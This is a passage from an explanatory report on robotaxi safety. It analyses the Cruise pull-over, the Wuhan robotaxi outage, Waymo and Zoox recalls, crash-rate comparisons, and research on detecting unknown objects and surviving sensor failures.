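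In San Francisco, waiting for a remote operator would probably have worked. The robotaxi contacted Cruise's operators in Arizona but started moving without waiting for an answer. They were connected within five seconds of the impact, when the pull-over was already under way. One later recalled seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Waiting a minute for them on a street with a 25 mph limit would have done very little harm.

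In other places, a stopped car is itself a hazard. A driver doing 70 mph who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs nearly 150 metres to stop. On a motorway at night, some drivers will not realise in time that the car ahead is stationary.

The choice depends on two probabilities. Let p be the chance that someone is under the car or touching it, and s the chance that another vehicle hits it while it waits. If the two outcomes would be equally bad, the car should stay put when p is greater than s. With invented figures:

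| Situation | p | s | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit something unidentified on a city street, one-minute wait | 10% | 0.01% | Stay |
| Hit a pedestrian on a motorway, ten-minute wait | 50% | 2% | Stay |
| Hit a piece of tyre on a motorway, ten-minute wait | 0.01% | 2% | Pull over |
| Hit something unidentified on a railway crossing, train approaching | 10% | Nearly 100% | Clear the track |

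Koopman's rule works better on the motorway than one might expect. Even if a rear-end crash were five times as bad as dragging someone, the car should stay put after hitting a pedestrian. It should move after hitting debris, so a rule that covered every uncertain collision would be too broad. On the railway crossing, staying put does not protect a person trapped under the car, because the train would hit them too.

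The length of the wait also matters, because s grows with every minute. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article published 100 days later, explains that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. The Republic reported that some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Other vehicles hit several of the robotaxis, and some passengers waited nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

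Koopman's rule would not have applied, because there had been no collision beforehand. With nobody under the wheels, p was close to zero, and pulling over would have been much safer if the cars could still drive without the connection. But any plan that relies on a remote operator can fail as it did in this outage, because the link may drop just when the car needs it, so the car also needs a rule it can apply on its own.

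Such a rule depends on estimating p with the same sensors that may just have failed to locate someone. After the car hits anything that might be a person, it is safest to assume the person is underneath unless the sensors clearly show them somewhere else. The car should then move only if waiting where it is would be more dangerous. Even then, it should move at a crawl, go no farther than necessary, and stop at once if a wheel meets unexplained resistance. In San Francisco, the robotaxi kept moving for another five seconds after traction control first reacted.

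## Waymo and Zoox recalls, 2024 to 2026: detecting something without judging it correctly

Cruise's robotaxi detected a collision but misjudged where the pedestrian was. Two other robotaxi companies, Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, have recalled their software over similar but less serious incidents. Their cars carry lidar, radar and cameras, and in many of these incidents the sensors detected the hazard but the software misjudged it.

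In these recalls, the company reports the defect to NHTSA and sends new software to its cars, often before it files the report. The cars seldom have to go to a garage. Each recall covers most or all of the driverless fleet, so the number of vehicles mainly reflects the fleet's size at the time, not how many cars went wrong.

| Year | Vehicles | What the cars met | What failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
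| 2024 | 444 (Waymo) | Pickup towed backwards | Predicted motion | Software |
| 2024 | 672 (Waymo) | Utility pole | Estimated harm | Software and map |
| 2025 | 1,212 (Waymo) | Chains and gates | Detection or response | Software |
| 2025 | 3,067 (Waymo) | Stopped school buses | Priority | Software |
| 2026 | 3,791 (Waymo) | Flooded roads | Estimated harm | Restricted operation, final remedy pending |
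| 2026 | 3,871 (Waymo) | Freeway construction zones | Detection and priority | Restricted operation, then software |
| 2026 | 105 (Zoox) | Heavy smoke at a fire | Detection | Software |

In all seven filings, the field for the cause of the defect is blank or marked as not reported. The companies describe each defect in only a few sentences, so the "what failed" column is partly interpretation.

### A pickup that did not go where it pointed

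On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's rearmost wheels were at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up behind it in that lane hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of how the pickup would move.

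Waymo does not say what its software predicted, but the software may have expected the pickup to travel in the direction it was pointing. Suppose the pickup was moving at 10 metres a second and pointing 15° away from the direction of the road. The software would then have predicted a sideways speed of 10 × sin 15°, or 2.6 metres a second. It would have expected the pickup to be a full lane away after a second and a half, when the pickup was still in front of the car. As with Uber's test car in Tempe, the measured velocity would have been a better guide than an assumption about how such objects normally move.

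Waymo began installing new software nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024.

### The pole and its damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it drove into a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen only if four conditions all held:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
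2. The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over near it.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The filing does not define the damage score. Presumably it estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do, so that the car does not brake hard for a plastic bag. The score is close to Driscoll's proposal to sort objects only by whether they are dangerous to hit. That scheme needs no class for poles, but it still fails if the software classes a pole as not dangerous. The Waymo car's estimate of C, the harm from hitting an obstacle, seems to have been too low, whereas the vessel in the container example held its speed because its estimate of p, the probability of an obstacle, was too low.

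Four conditions may sound like a lot of protection. If each held for one pole in 100, independently of the others, all four would hold for one in 100 million. But an alley makes several of them likely at once, because poles there often stand in the roadway with no kerb and little else around them. If the first, third and fourth conditions each held half the time in alleys, and the low score still affected one pole in 100, all four would hold for one pole in 800. (These figures are invented.)

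The fourth condition also helps explain how such a fault can go unnoticed. A car that gives a pole a low score will still avoid hitting it if there is a rubbish bin beside it, or if the map shows a kerb. Waymo's cars could have passed thousands of poles safely for reasons unrelated to the poles, and a test that counted only collisions would not have revealed the low scores.

Waymo updated both the software and the map, and had finished by 6 June. The map update adds a hard edge in front of poles, which protects the car even if it still misjudges them, but only where the map is accurate. The software update should also help with poles too new to be on the map.

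### Slowing down for a flood

In the flood recall, too, the car detected a hazard and then underestimated it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood then swept the car into a creek, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*.

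Slowing down was a sensible first step. A car braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs 53 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 13 metres from 20 mph. A car that approaches the water at 20 mph therefore has more time to examine it and can still stop at the edge. The Waymo car slowed down but did not stop before the water.

Driving slowly removes much of the danger in fog, but in a flood the danger comes mostly from the depth and the current, which don't depend on the car's speed. A car that weighs 2.2 tonnes floats once it displaces 2.2 cubic metres of water. If it were a watertight box covering about 9 square metres of road, that would take about 25 centimetres of water above its underside. A current can push the car off the road before then, because the tyres lose grip as the water lifts it.

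Carrying on slowly was a compromise between driving through a puddle and stopping for a flood. It was safe only if the water was shallow, so it was not graceful degradation, although it looked like it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the water is deep enough to wreck a $100,000 car. Driving in has an expected cost of $5,000, even with nobody on board, and slowing down hardly reduces it, while a detour costs a few dollars. The car would still have passed a test that checked only whether it reacted to water.

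A car cannot easily tell how deep water is from its surface, and one that stopped at every puddle would be useless in the rain. Stopping can also cause problems in a flood. On 18 November 2026, a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) quotes local news reports that other drivers had to go around it through deeper water. Elsewhere, three remote specialists took half an hour to move a stuck car into the right-hand lane, and Waymo suspended service for the rest of the day. The reports do not say whether Waymo had made its cars more cautious after the recall. Stopping is much better than driving into a creek, but a car that can detect water from a distance should turn off or pull aside before it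 blocks a passable lane.

### Chains, gates and smoke

Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars had 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. No one was injured. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, but does not give the number of collisions for each cause.

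Chains are hard to detect. Lidar scan lines spaced 0.1° apart are about 5 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so a chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between two lines and return few points or none. Software that removes isolated points as noise may then delete any that do come back. A closed gate should return plenty of points, so the gate collisions may have had more to do with how the vehicles responded to the gates than with whether they detected them.

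NHTSA had opened an inquiry in May 2024, citing collisions with gates and chains. Waymo said it was already working on the problem, and installed the final update across the fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024. It told NHTSA that the new software made these collisions significantly less likely but did not say by how much. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and the filing does not include that car's software version.

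Zoox's recall is a clearer case of failed detection. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas came to a fire that was obscured by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox reports that the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee guided it back out, and firefighters then placed cones.

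Smoke can hide people and hoses, much as it can hide a vehicle from the cameras in NHTSA's Tesla investigation. It is also a sign that emergency crews may be working behind it, so a car should react to the smoke itself instead of waiting to detect a firefighter. Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, and on 15 July it released software to detect heavy smoke better. Zoox said this was the only such event it had found. But Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before the recall became public, the head of NHTSA had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews.

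### When two correct rules conflict

The school-bus recall shows that a car can detect a hazard and respond correctly, then abandon that response because of another rule. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but some then set off again while the lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars also had a rule against holding up buses and other priority vehicles. While waiting, a car could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

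Both rules were reasonable and had been in the software for some time. The problem began in August 2025, when a release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions made a car more likely to decide that it was holding up the bus, and the second rule then overrode the first. An engineer who tested the prediction software by itself could easily have missed this. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the behaviour. By 17 November 2025 it had installed software that prioritises staying stopped over clearing the way.

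The update may not have been enough. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether it had worked, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The freeway recall involved errors in both recognising construction zones and prioritising hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events. In six, in Phoenix in April 2026, cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. In the other seven, all on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says these cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A planner that treats the surrounding traffic as the greater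 danger may steer between cones to reach the empty lane behind them.

The remedy improves recognition of construction zones, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down reduces the danger here because a worker is much more likely to survive being hit at 20 mph than at 60.

Two other recalls fit none of the four types of failure, because the software judged the situation correctly and then lost track of it. In one, a Waymo car obeyed a police officer directing traffic, but something then briefly hid the officer from view and the car was in a collision. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes the other, in which Zoox found that a stopped car could lose track of a person lying close beside it and drive off. An instruction to stop should remain in force until someone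 cancels it. Koopman's advice after the Cruise crash about people the software has lost track of also applies to the Zoox car.

### Restricting the fleet or changing the software

A company can deal with a hazard its cars misjudge by changing the software or by keeping the cars away from it. Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the same day as the San Antonio flood, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars out of conditions where they were likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. This in effect narrowed the operational design domain. New software for the construction zones took longer, reaching the last car about six weeks after the Bay Area events.

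A restriction works even if the car's judgement has not improved, but someone has to predict where the hazard will be. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The restriction was already in place, although these may have been slower streets that it did not cover. NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final flood remedy in an amended report, but no later filing appears to do so.

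Waymo has used both approaches on freeways, and neither has worked for long. After the Phoenix events, it restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars dealt with closures, but the Bay Area events followed within a month. It then stopped freeway trips, updated the software and began to resume them on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway service everywhere. It filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles on 19 November and was still working on a remedy at the end of the month.

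Knowing when to lift a restriction is the hard part. Suppose the cars wrongly enter one in every 1,000 closed lanes they encounter, and an update is meant to lower that rate. The fleet would have to pass about 3,000 closures without a mistake before anyone could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of closure the cars had encountered, and road crews lay out cones in many ways.

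Waymo's June remedy also let remote staff do more to help a car that enters a construction zone. That helps one car but may not work for hundreds at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in 2025, about 1,600 Waymo cars stalled because they needed a person's confirmation before crossing junctions with dead traffic lights, and the requests overwhelmed the staff.

### What the crash rates show

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. Its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) compares their crashes over that distance, regardless of fault, with those average human drivers would have had driving as far on surface streets in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (55 fewer), 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed (357 fewer), and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

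The first of those figures implies that human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes and that Waymo had about three. Because a count of three could easily have been higher or lower by chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%, even if the human benchmark were exact.

These are the company's own calculations, but other evidence supports them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Newer human-driven cars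 with modern driver assistance did only slightly better than the average car, so outdated vehicles do not explain the gap.

Jang's own study uses federal reports from 2021 to 2024 to examine which types of crash robotaxis have, not how often they crash. Single-vehicle crashes, which include those with poles, made up 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share of robotaxi crashes as of human drivers' crashes. This is evidence that robotaxis don't constantly run into fixed objects. But many human single-vehicle crashes involve alcohol, speeding or tiredness, so robotaxis can have far fewer of them and still be worse than people at noticing a chain.

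Jang also found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Differences in occupancy accounted for about 42% of the gap between robotaxis and human drivers in how often a crash caused an injury. Some of Waymo's advantage on injuries may therefore come from carrying fewer people. The car in the San Antonio flood was empty, so it added nothing to the injury figures, but a passenger in it could have drowned.

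Most of the events behind these recalls barely affect the averages. The barrier collisions injured nobody, the freeway incidents were not collisions, and Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. Even serious failures can have little effect on an average if the object is rare enough. Suppose a certain object turns up once every 10 million miles, or 27 times in 271 million. If human drivers have a serious crash with it 1% of the time and robotaxis 10% of the time, it adds about three serious crashes to the robotaxi fleet's total. Waymo's reduction would still be 90%, down from 95%.

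Cars running the same software also tend to make the same mistakes in the same conditions. If a confusing row of cones misleads one human driver in ten, independently of the others, the chance that it misleads seven in a row is one in 10 million. For seven cars with the same software, the chance is closer to one in ten. That helps explain why two Waymo cars could hit the same pickup and seven could enter closed lanes on the same day. But one software update can correct the whole fleet.

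Before the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Comparing the cars with human drivers helps decide whether the cars should be on the road at all, but it is a poor reason to tolerate a fault that a software update can fix, because the risk falls on children getting off a bus rather than evenly on all road users.

The average is a much better argument against taking the whole fleet off the road. Waymo (2026) reported a total of a little over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet was covering about 17 million miles a month by June. People driving those miles at the benchmark rate would have had about three more serious crashes a month than the fleet did. A ban limited to freeways avoids most of those extra crashes, as long as passengers still take the robotaxi by a slower route instead of driving themselves.

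## Experiments on unknown objects and failing sensors

Recall filings describe a failure in a few sentences, but researchers can run thousands of recorded scenes through a detector and count its mistakes. They have mostly run two separate kinds of experiment, and a detector can do well in one and badly in the other. In the first, every sensor works but the scene contains a kind of object that was absent from the detector's training data, and researchers check whether the software flags it as unknown. In the second, the objects are ordinary cars and pedestrians, and researchers damage or disconnect a sensor.

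### Scoring how unfamiliar an object looks

Most methods for flagging unknown objects compute one extra number for each detection and compare it with a threshold. The simplest uses softmax confidence and flags any object whose top class scores too low, which would miss the kangaroo in the earlier example. Energy also takes account of the overall level of the raw scores:

E = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The person on the crossing (raw scores 9, 6 and 4) and the kangaroo (1, −2 and −4) had identical softmax outputs, but their energies were −9.1 and −1.1. Higher energy means a less familiar object, so a threshold of −5 would separate them. This works only if unknown objects get low raw scores, and nothing in ordinary training ensures that they do.

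Feature-distance methods look inside the network, at the list of numbers (features) from which it calculates the scores. Engineers record the average features μ of each known class and their spread, the covariance matrix Σ. They then measure how far a new object's features f lie from the nearest class, usually with the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

With a single feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. Its weakness is that the network learned its features to tell known classes apart, so it may have discarded the information that makes a new object different. The null-space method for sonar looks for that discarded information.

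*ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) is a newer method that compares objects with written descriptions. It uses a sentence for each known class, such as "This object is a pedestrian", and converts it into a list of numbers with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. A small added network learns to convert the lidar features of each known object into a similar list. On the road, the software compares each detected object with the stored sentences and flags it if none matches well. It cannot identify the unknown object because it has no sentence describing it.

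Kösel and colleagues found that the language comparison was also not enough on its own, because the similarity scores of known and unknown objects overlapped heavily. They had to multiply the similarity by the length of the object's feature vector, which tends to be shorter for objects unlike the training data.

### Results on nuScenes

Kösel and colleagues tested these scores on nuScenes, treating nine classes that the standard detection task leaves out as unknown. They trained only on scenes without these objects and used two measures to summarise the results. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown object scores as less familiar than a randomly chosen known one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The false-positive rate at 95% (FPR-95) is the share of unknown objects that pass as known when the threshold is set so that 95% of known objects pass.

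They used two versions of the same detector, one that divides the lidar points into small boxes (voxels) and one that divides them into vertical columns (pillars):

| Score | Unknown objects passed as known, voxels | Unknown objects passed as known, pillars | AUROC, voxels | AUROC, pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 44.6% | 46.0% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| Energy | 73.8% | 89.2% | 82.2% | 78.8% |
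| Classifier trained on rescaled objects | 37.0% | 66.7% | 89.0% | 84.2% |
| ALOOD | 37.3% | 38.8% | 90.2% | 91.2% |

Energy came last with both voxels and pillars, even though it separates the person from the kangaroo well in theory. The third method trains a classifier on known objects stretched or shrunk to odd sizes. It was marginally the best with voxels, but with pillars it failed to flag two-thirds of the unknown objects. ALOOD was much more consistent, although it beat plain softmax confidence by only about seven percentage points.

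All four methods score only objects for which the detector has produced a box, so the table may understate how many unknown objects a car would miss. Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting What Matters* that testing on held-out classes also limits the unknown objects to those the dataset contains. The usual alternative, pasting foreign objects into lidar scans, leaves artefacts around them that a network can learn to spot.

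### Five hundred false flags for each unknown object

The thresholds in that table wrongly flag 5% of known objects, and known objects far outnumber unknown ones. If one object in 10,000 is unknown, a car will wrongly flag about 500 known objects for every unknown one it passes. Even if the software caught every unknown object, only about one flag in 500 would be correct.

ALOOD misses 37% of unknown objects, so it would raise about 800 false flags for each one it catches. To raise only one false flag for each true one, it would have to wrongly flag no more than one known object in 10,000. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how rare unknown objects are.

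A car needs to react only to flagged objects in its path. If only 2% of the objects it passes are in its path, it would react to ten of 500 false flags. That is still too many for emergency braking, but perhaps not for slowing down slightly.

### Chairs and surfboards on the road

Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, built a test with more realistic proportions. They drove a car with eight cameras and a high-resolution lidar past objects lying on real roads. Two of the 70 recordings show objects they came across by chance, including a bucket on a highway. They staged the other 68 on quiet roads, using chairs, surfboards, a computer monitor and other items. They chose objects that did not appear in the training data, even under catch-all labels such as "other object".

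A typical scan contains about 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to the foreign object. In one scan, the network labelled a chair "other vehicle" with high certainty. Five standard methods for detecting anomalies all did badly. An ensemble of three separately trained networks, which uses disagreement between them as a warning, was the best of the five on most measures.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, improved on this considerably. Their two main changes were to create artificial anomalies by raising patches of road into smooth random lumps, labelled as unknown during training, and to train a small module that adjusts each point's unfamiliarity score according to its pattern of class scores. The adjustment matters because most lidar points come from roads and buildings, and networks tend to be overconfident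 about classes that are so common in their training data.

The results below are for the 51 test recordings. Here the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary points wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the anomalous ones, which is the reverse of ALOOD's definition. Average precision, unlike AUROC, falls sharply when false flags far outnumber true ones. The last column is calculated from the published object scores.

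| Method | AUROC | False-positive rate | Average precision | Objects found | Flagged objects that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw score | 84.5% | 81.5% | 1.0% | 26.1% | 1% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 86.7% | 58.1% | 5.2% | 16.8% | 8% |
| Neural Distribution Prior, entropy | 98.4% | 9.8% | 29.5% | 16.3% | 14% |
| Neural Distribution Prior, extended energy | 99.3% | 3.3% | 61.3% | 25.6% | 40% |

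The two versions of the new method differ in which basic score the module adjusts. Their AUROCs are less than one percentage point apart, but one has twice the average precision of the other. Even the better version would flag about 3,300 ordinary points in a typical scan to catch 95% of a few dozen anomalous ones.

In the object columns, the best version found about a quarter of the objects, no more than the crude highest-raw-score method, but it raised about 1.5 false objects for each real one, compared with about 90 for the crude method. The test counts an object as found only if the software's outline overlaps the true one by at least half. This is stricter than braking requires, since a car could brake for a chair after detecting only its legs.

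The artificial lumps probably suit this test well, since most of the test objects are also compact and sit on a road. They may be less suitable for an object with a different shape and position, such as a chain hanging across a driveway. When the researchers trained the network using only the real unlabelled objects already in the training data, such as bins and parking meters, average precision on the validation recordings was 2%, against 74% for the full method. The network seems to have learned those particular objects instead of what an unfamiliar one looks like.

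The evaluation also stops at 50 metres, because one of the main training datasets has no labels beyond that distance. By the earlier rough calculation, a car that detects an obstacle 50 metres ahead can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 72 km/h or less, so these scores are of little use for judging performance on motorways.

### When unknown objects cannot be learned

Better methods may keep raising these scores, but mathematical limits constrain what any method can guarantee. Fang and colleagues examined these limits in a 2022 paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call a problem learnable if some algorithm, trained only on known classes, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible error rate as its training data grow. The algorithm must do this for every kind of unknown object under consideration, without being told which kind it will meet.

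An algorithm trained only on known objects cannot, in general, learn the best rule for flagging unknown ones if both can produce the same sensor data. For example, a bin, which is known, and a dumped fridge, which is not, might return identical lidar points. The best rule is to accept those points as a bin in a town where nobody dumps fridges, but to flag them in a town where dumped fridges are common. The training data contain only bins, so they are the same for both towns, and any algorithm learns the same rule for both. That rule must be wrong in one of them, however many scans of bins are added.

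Learning can fail even when known and unknown objects do not overlap. If there are infinitely many possible inputs and the family of classifiers is too limited, the family may contain no boundary that excludes every place where unknown objects could lie.

Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, observe that some conditions behind these impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they work out when learning is still possible. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish uniform learning, where one amount of training data has to be enough for every case, from non-uniform learning, where the amount may depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the looser, non-uniform definition. This may be of limited use to an engineer, because it does not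 establish in advance how much data a particular case needs.

The theory allows for many useful detectors, but a maker should say which unknown objects its detector can handle. No maker can guarantee detection of unknown objects in general. A specific claim, such as "detects any solid object over 30 centimetres high within 50 metres on a flat road", may be achievable and can be tested.

### Switching off the lidar

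*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tests how losing sensors affects several detectors that do well when every sensor works. These detectors merge camera and lidar features into one map seen from above (a bird's-eye view, or BEV). One of them, BEVFusion-AD, scored 68.1 on nuScenes with all its sensors. The score is mean average precision, as for the mine detectors, but on a scale of 0 to 100. Without cameras it scored 57.3. Without lidar it scored 0.0, although all six cameras were still working.

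The network had learned to rely so heavily on lidar that it could not use the images alone. An empty lidar scan also makes the merged map unlike those the later layers were trained on, so the good camera features become less useful too.

The remedy, Grace-BEV, adds a second route, independent of lidar, from the images to the map. One small module controls the mix of the two routes, and another adjusts how much of the image and lidar features reaches the final detector. The researchers first train the camera route alone, then train the combination with lidar data removed from a quarter of the examples and camera data removed from another quarter.

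With these changes, BEVFusion-AD's score without lidar rose from 0.0 to 34.7, half its score of 69.2 with all sensors. The score is not the percentage of objects the car found, because false detections also lower it. In a sister version of the system, the score without lidar was 32.8, almost the same as the 32.6 of a camera-only detector. Grace-BEV therefore lets the car fall back on its cameras, which is about as much as can be expected without lidar, although three existing designs did somewhat better in the same comparison, scoring between 37.8 and 41.0.

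Most of the improvement came from rehearsing sensor failures during training. When training included camera failures but no lidar failures, the score without lidar was only 5.2. Rehearsal was not enough on its own. It raised the ordinary sister detector's score without lidar from zero to 12.1, but cut its score with all sensors from 66.9 to 56.1. A fallback also needs at least one sensor that still provides usable data. In the heaviest simulated snow, which corrupts both cameras and lidar, every detector scored below 3, with or without the new design.

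### Three sensors and real snow

*Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, NeurIPS 2025) adds radar to camera and lidar. The system divides the view from above into patches, converts each sensor's features for a patch into a common format, and then gives each sensor a weight for that patch. It is trained on all seven possible combinations of the three sensors, so the same network can run with any of them.

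They tested it on K-Radar, a dataset recorded partly in real fog, sleet and snow. These are the average-precision scores for detecting saloon cars:

| Sensors | All conditions | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, lidar and radar | 79.3 | 65.8 |
| Damaged camera, lidar and radar | 77.6 | 65.4 |
| Camera, damaged lidar and radar | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| Camera and radar | 52.7 | 57.2 |
| Lidar alone | 73.0 | 54.5 |
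| Radar alone | 47.3 | 56.5 |
| Camera alone | 14.8 | Not given |

Damaging the camera lowers the score by less than two points, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the camera contributed very little in the first place, as its score when used alone shows. Paek and Kong acknowledge that their camera network is weak. Damaging the lidar lowers the score by 20 points. A damaged lidar was still better than none, so a car that switches off every degraded sensor may discard useful data.

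In heavy snow, radar alone slightly outperformed lidar alone, and for buses and trucks it scored 51.2 to lidar's 37.8. This is good evidence for carrying a second type of sensor, and better evidence than the invented figures in the discussion of Tesla, because these results were measured in real snow.

Adding a sensor can also make detection worse. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to two existing lidar-radar detectors and found that in bad weather it helped little or did harm. Snow on the lens covers part of the picture, and the network cannot easily identify which part to ignore. Training the network to produce a confidence map on its own did not reliably help. They got better results, up to 7.4 points above lidar and radar alone, by labelling images as clean, partly blocked or fully blocked and using those labels to train the network to identify reliable pixels.

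A weight that a network learns only to detect more cars does not measure whether a sensor is working. In Grace-BEV, the average weight on the lidar-guided image route was 0.81 with working sensors and still 0.49 with no lidar data. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this weight as an estimate of the lidar's reliability. A car that slowed down only when the weight approached zero might not slow down even after losing all its lidar data.

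Robustness to one fault is also a poor guide to robustness to another. In *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors under eight simulated faults. SparseFusion scored 70.5 with clean data and 68.2 when the lidar lost most of its distant points. Its score fell to 32.4 when a 90° sector was missing, and to 5.2 when most of the laser beams were missing. MoME had the best clean score, 72.1, and the worst score in low light, 44.6. A buyer who saw results for only one fault could easily choose the wrong system.

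### Why these are separate abilities

The sensor-loss tests score detectors only on familiar classes: ten on nuScenes, and saloon cars and large vehicles on K-Radar. A detector that ignored every chair, kangaroo and surfboard would lose no points, so being "robust to sensor failure" in these tests does not mean being safe when something unexpected happens.

Failing sensors and unknown objects are also different kinds of problem, much as covariate shift differs from semantic shift. A network that has lost its lidar can still find a familiar pattern in the camera images, but an unknown object matches no pattern the network has learned.

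Engineers can also train a system for sensor failure much more thoroughly than for unknown objects. A car has only a handful of sensors, so a training program can remove each of them in turn, and Grace-BEV's result without this training shows how much it helps. Nobody can list every object that might fall off a lorry. The artificial lumps in the Neural Distribution Prior are meant to prepare a system for such objects, but they cover only a small part of what could appear.

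None of these studies combined the two problems, for example by putting a chair on the road in thick fog. The two can easily happen together, since a storm can bring down branches while its rain degrades the sensors.

### Abstention with a guarantee

With conformal prediction, the software gives a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, instead of a single label. The method works with any classifier. Engineers take n labelled examples that the network did not train on and give each the score −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. A high score means the network did badly on that example.

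Suppose they have 999 examples and want the set to contain the true label 90% of the time. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 900th as the threshold q. In general, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), where n is the number of examples and α is the permitted error rate. If q is 1.6, the set includes every label with a probability of at least exp(−1.6), or about 20%. For an ambiguous image, the set might contain both "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and the planner can then allow for both.

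In *Beyond Confidence*, Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025) add a second threshold for abstention, which means withholding an answer. They choose the threshold to maximise the difference between the share of unreliable predictions the software withholds and the share of reliable ones it withholds.

The 90% guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate or its probabilities are unrealistic, as long as new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples, so that a new input is no more likely to have a high score than any of the old ones. Fog or blur breaks this condition. If blur reduces the probability of the correct label from 30% to 15%, that label falls below the 20% cut-off and is left out of the set. When this happens often enough, the correct label is missing more than 10% of the time.

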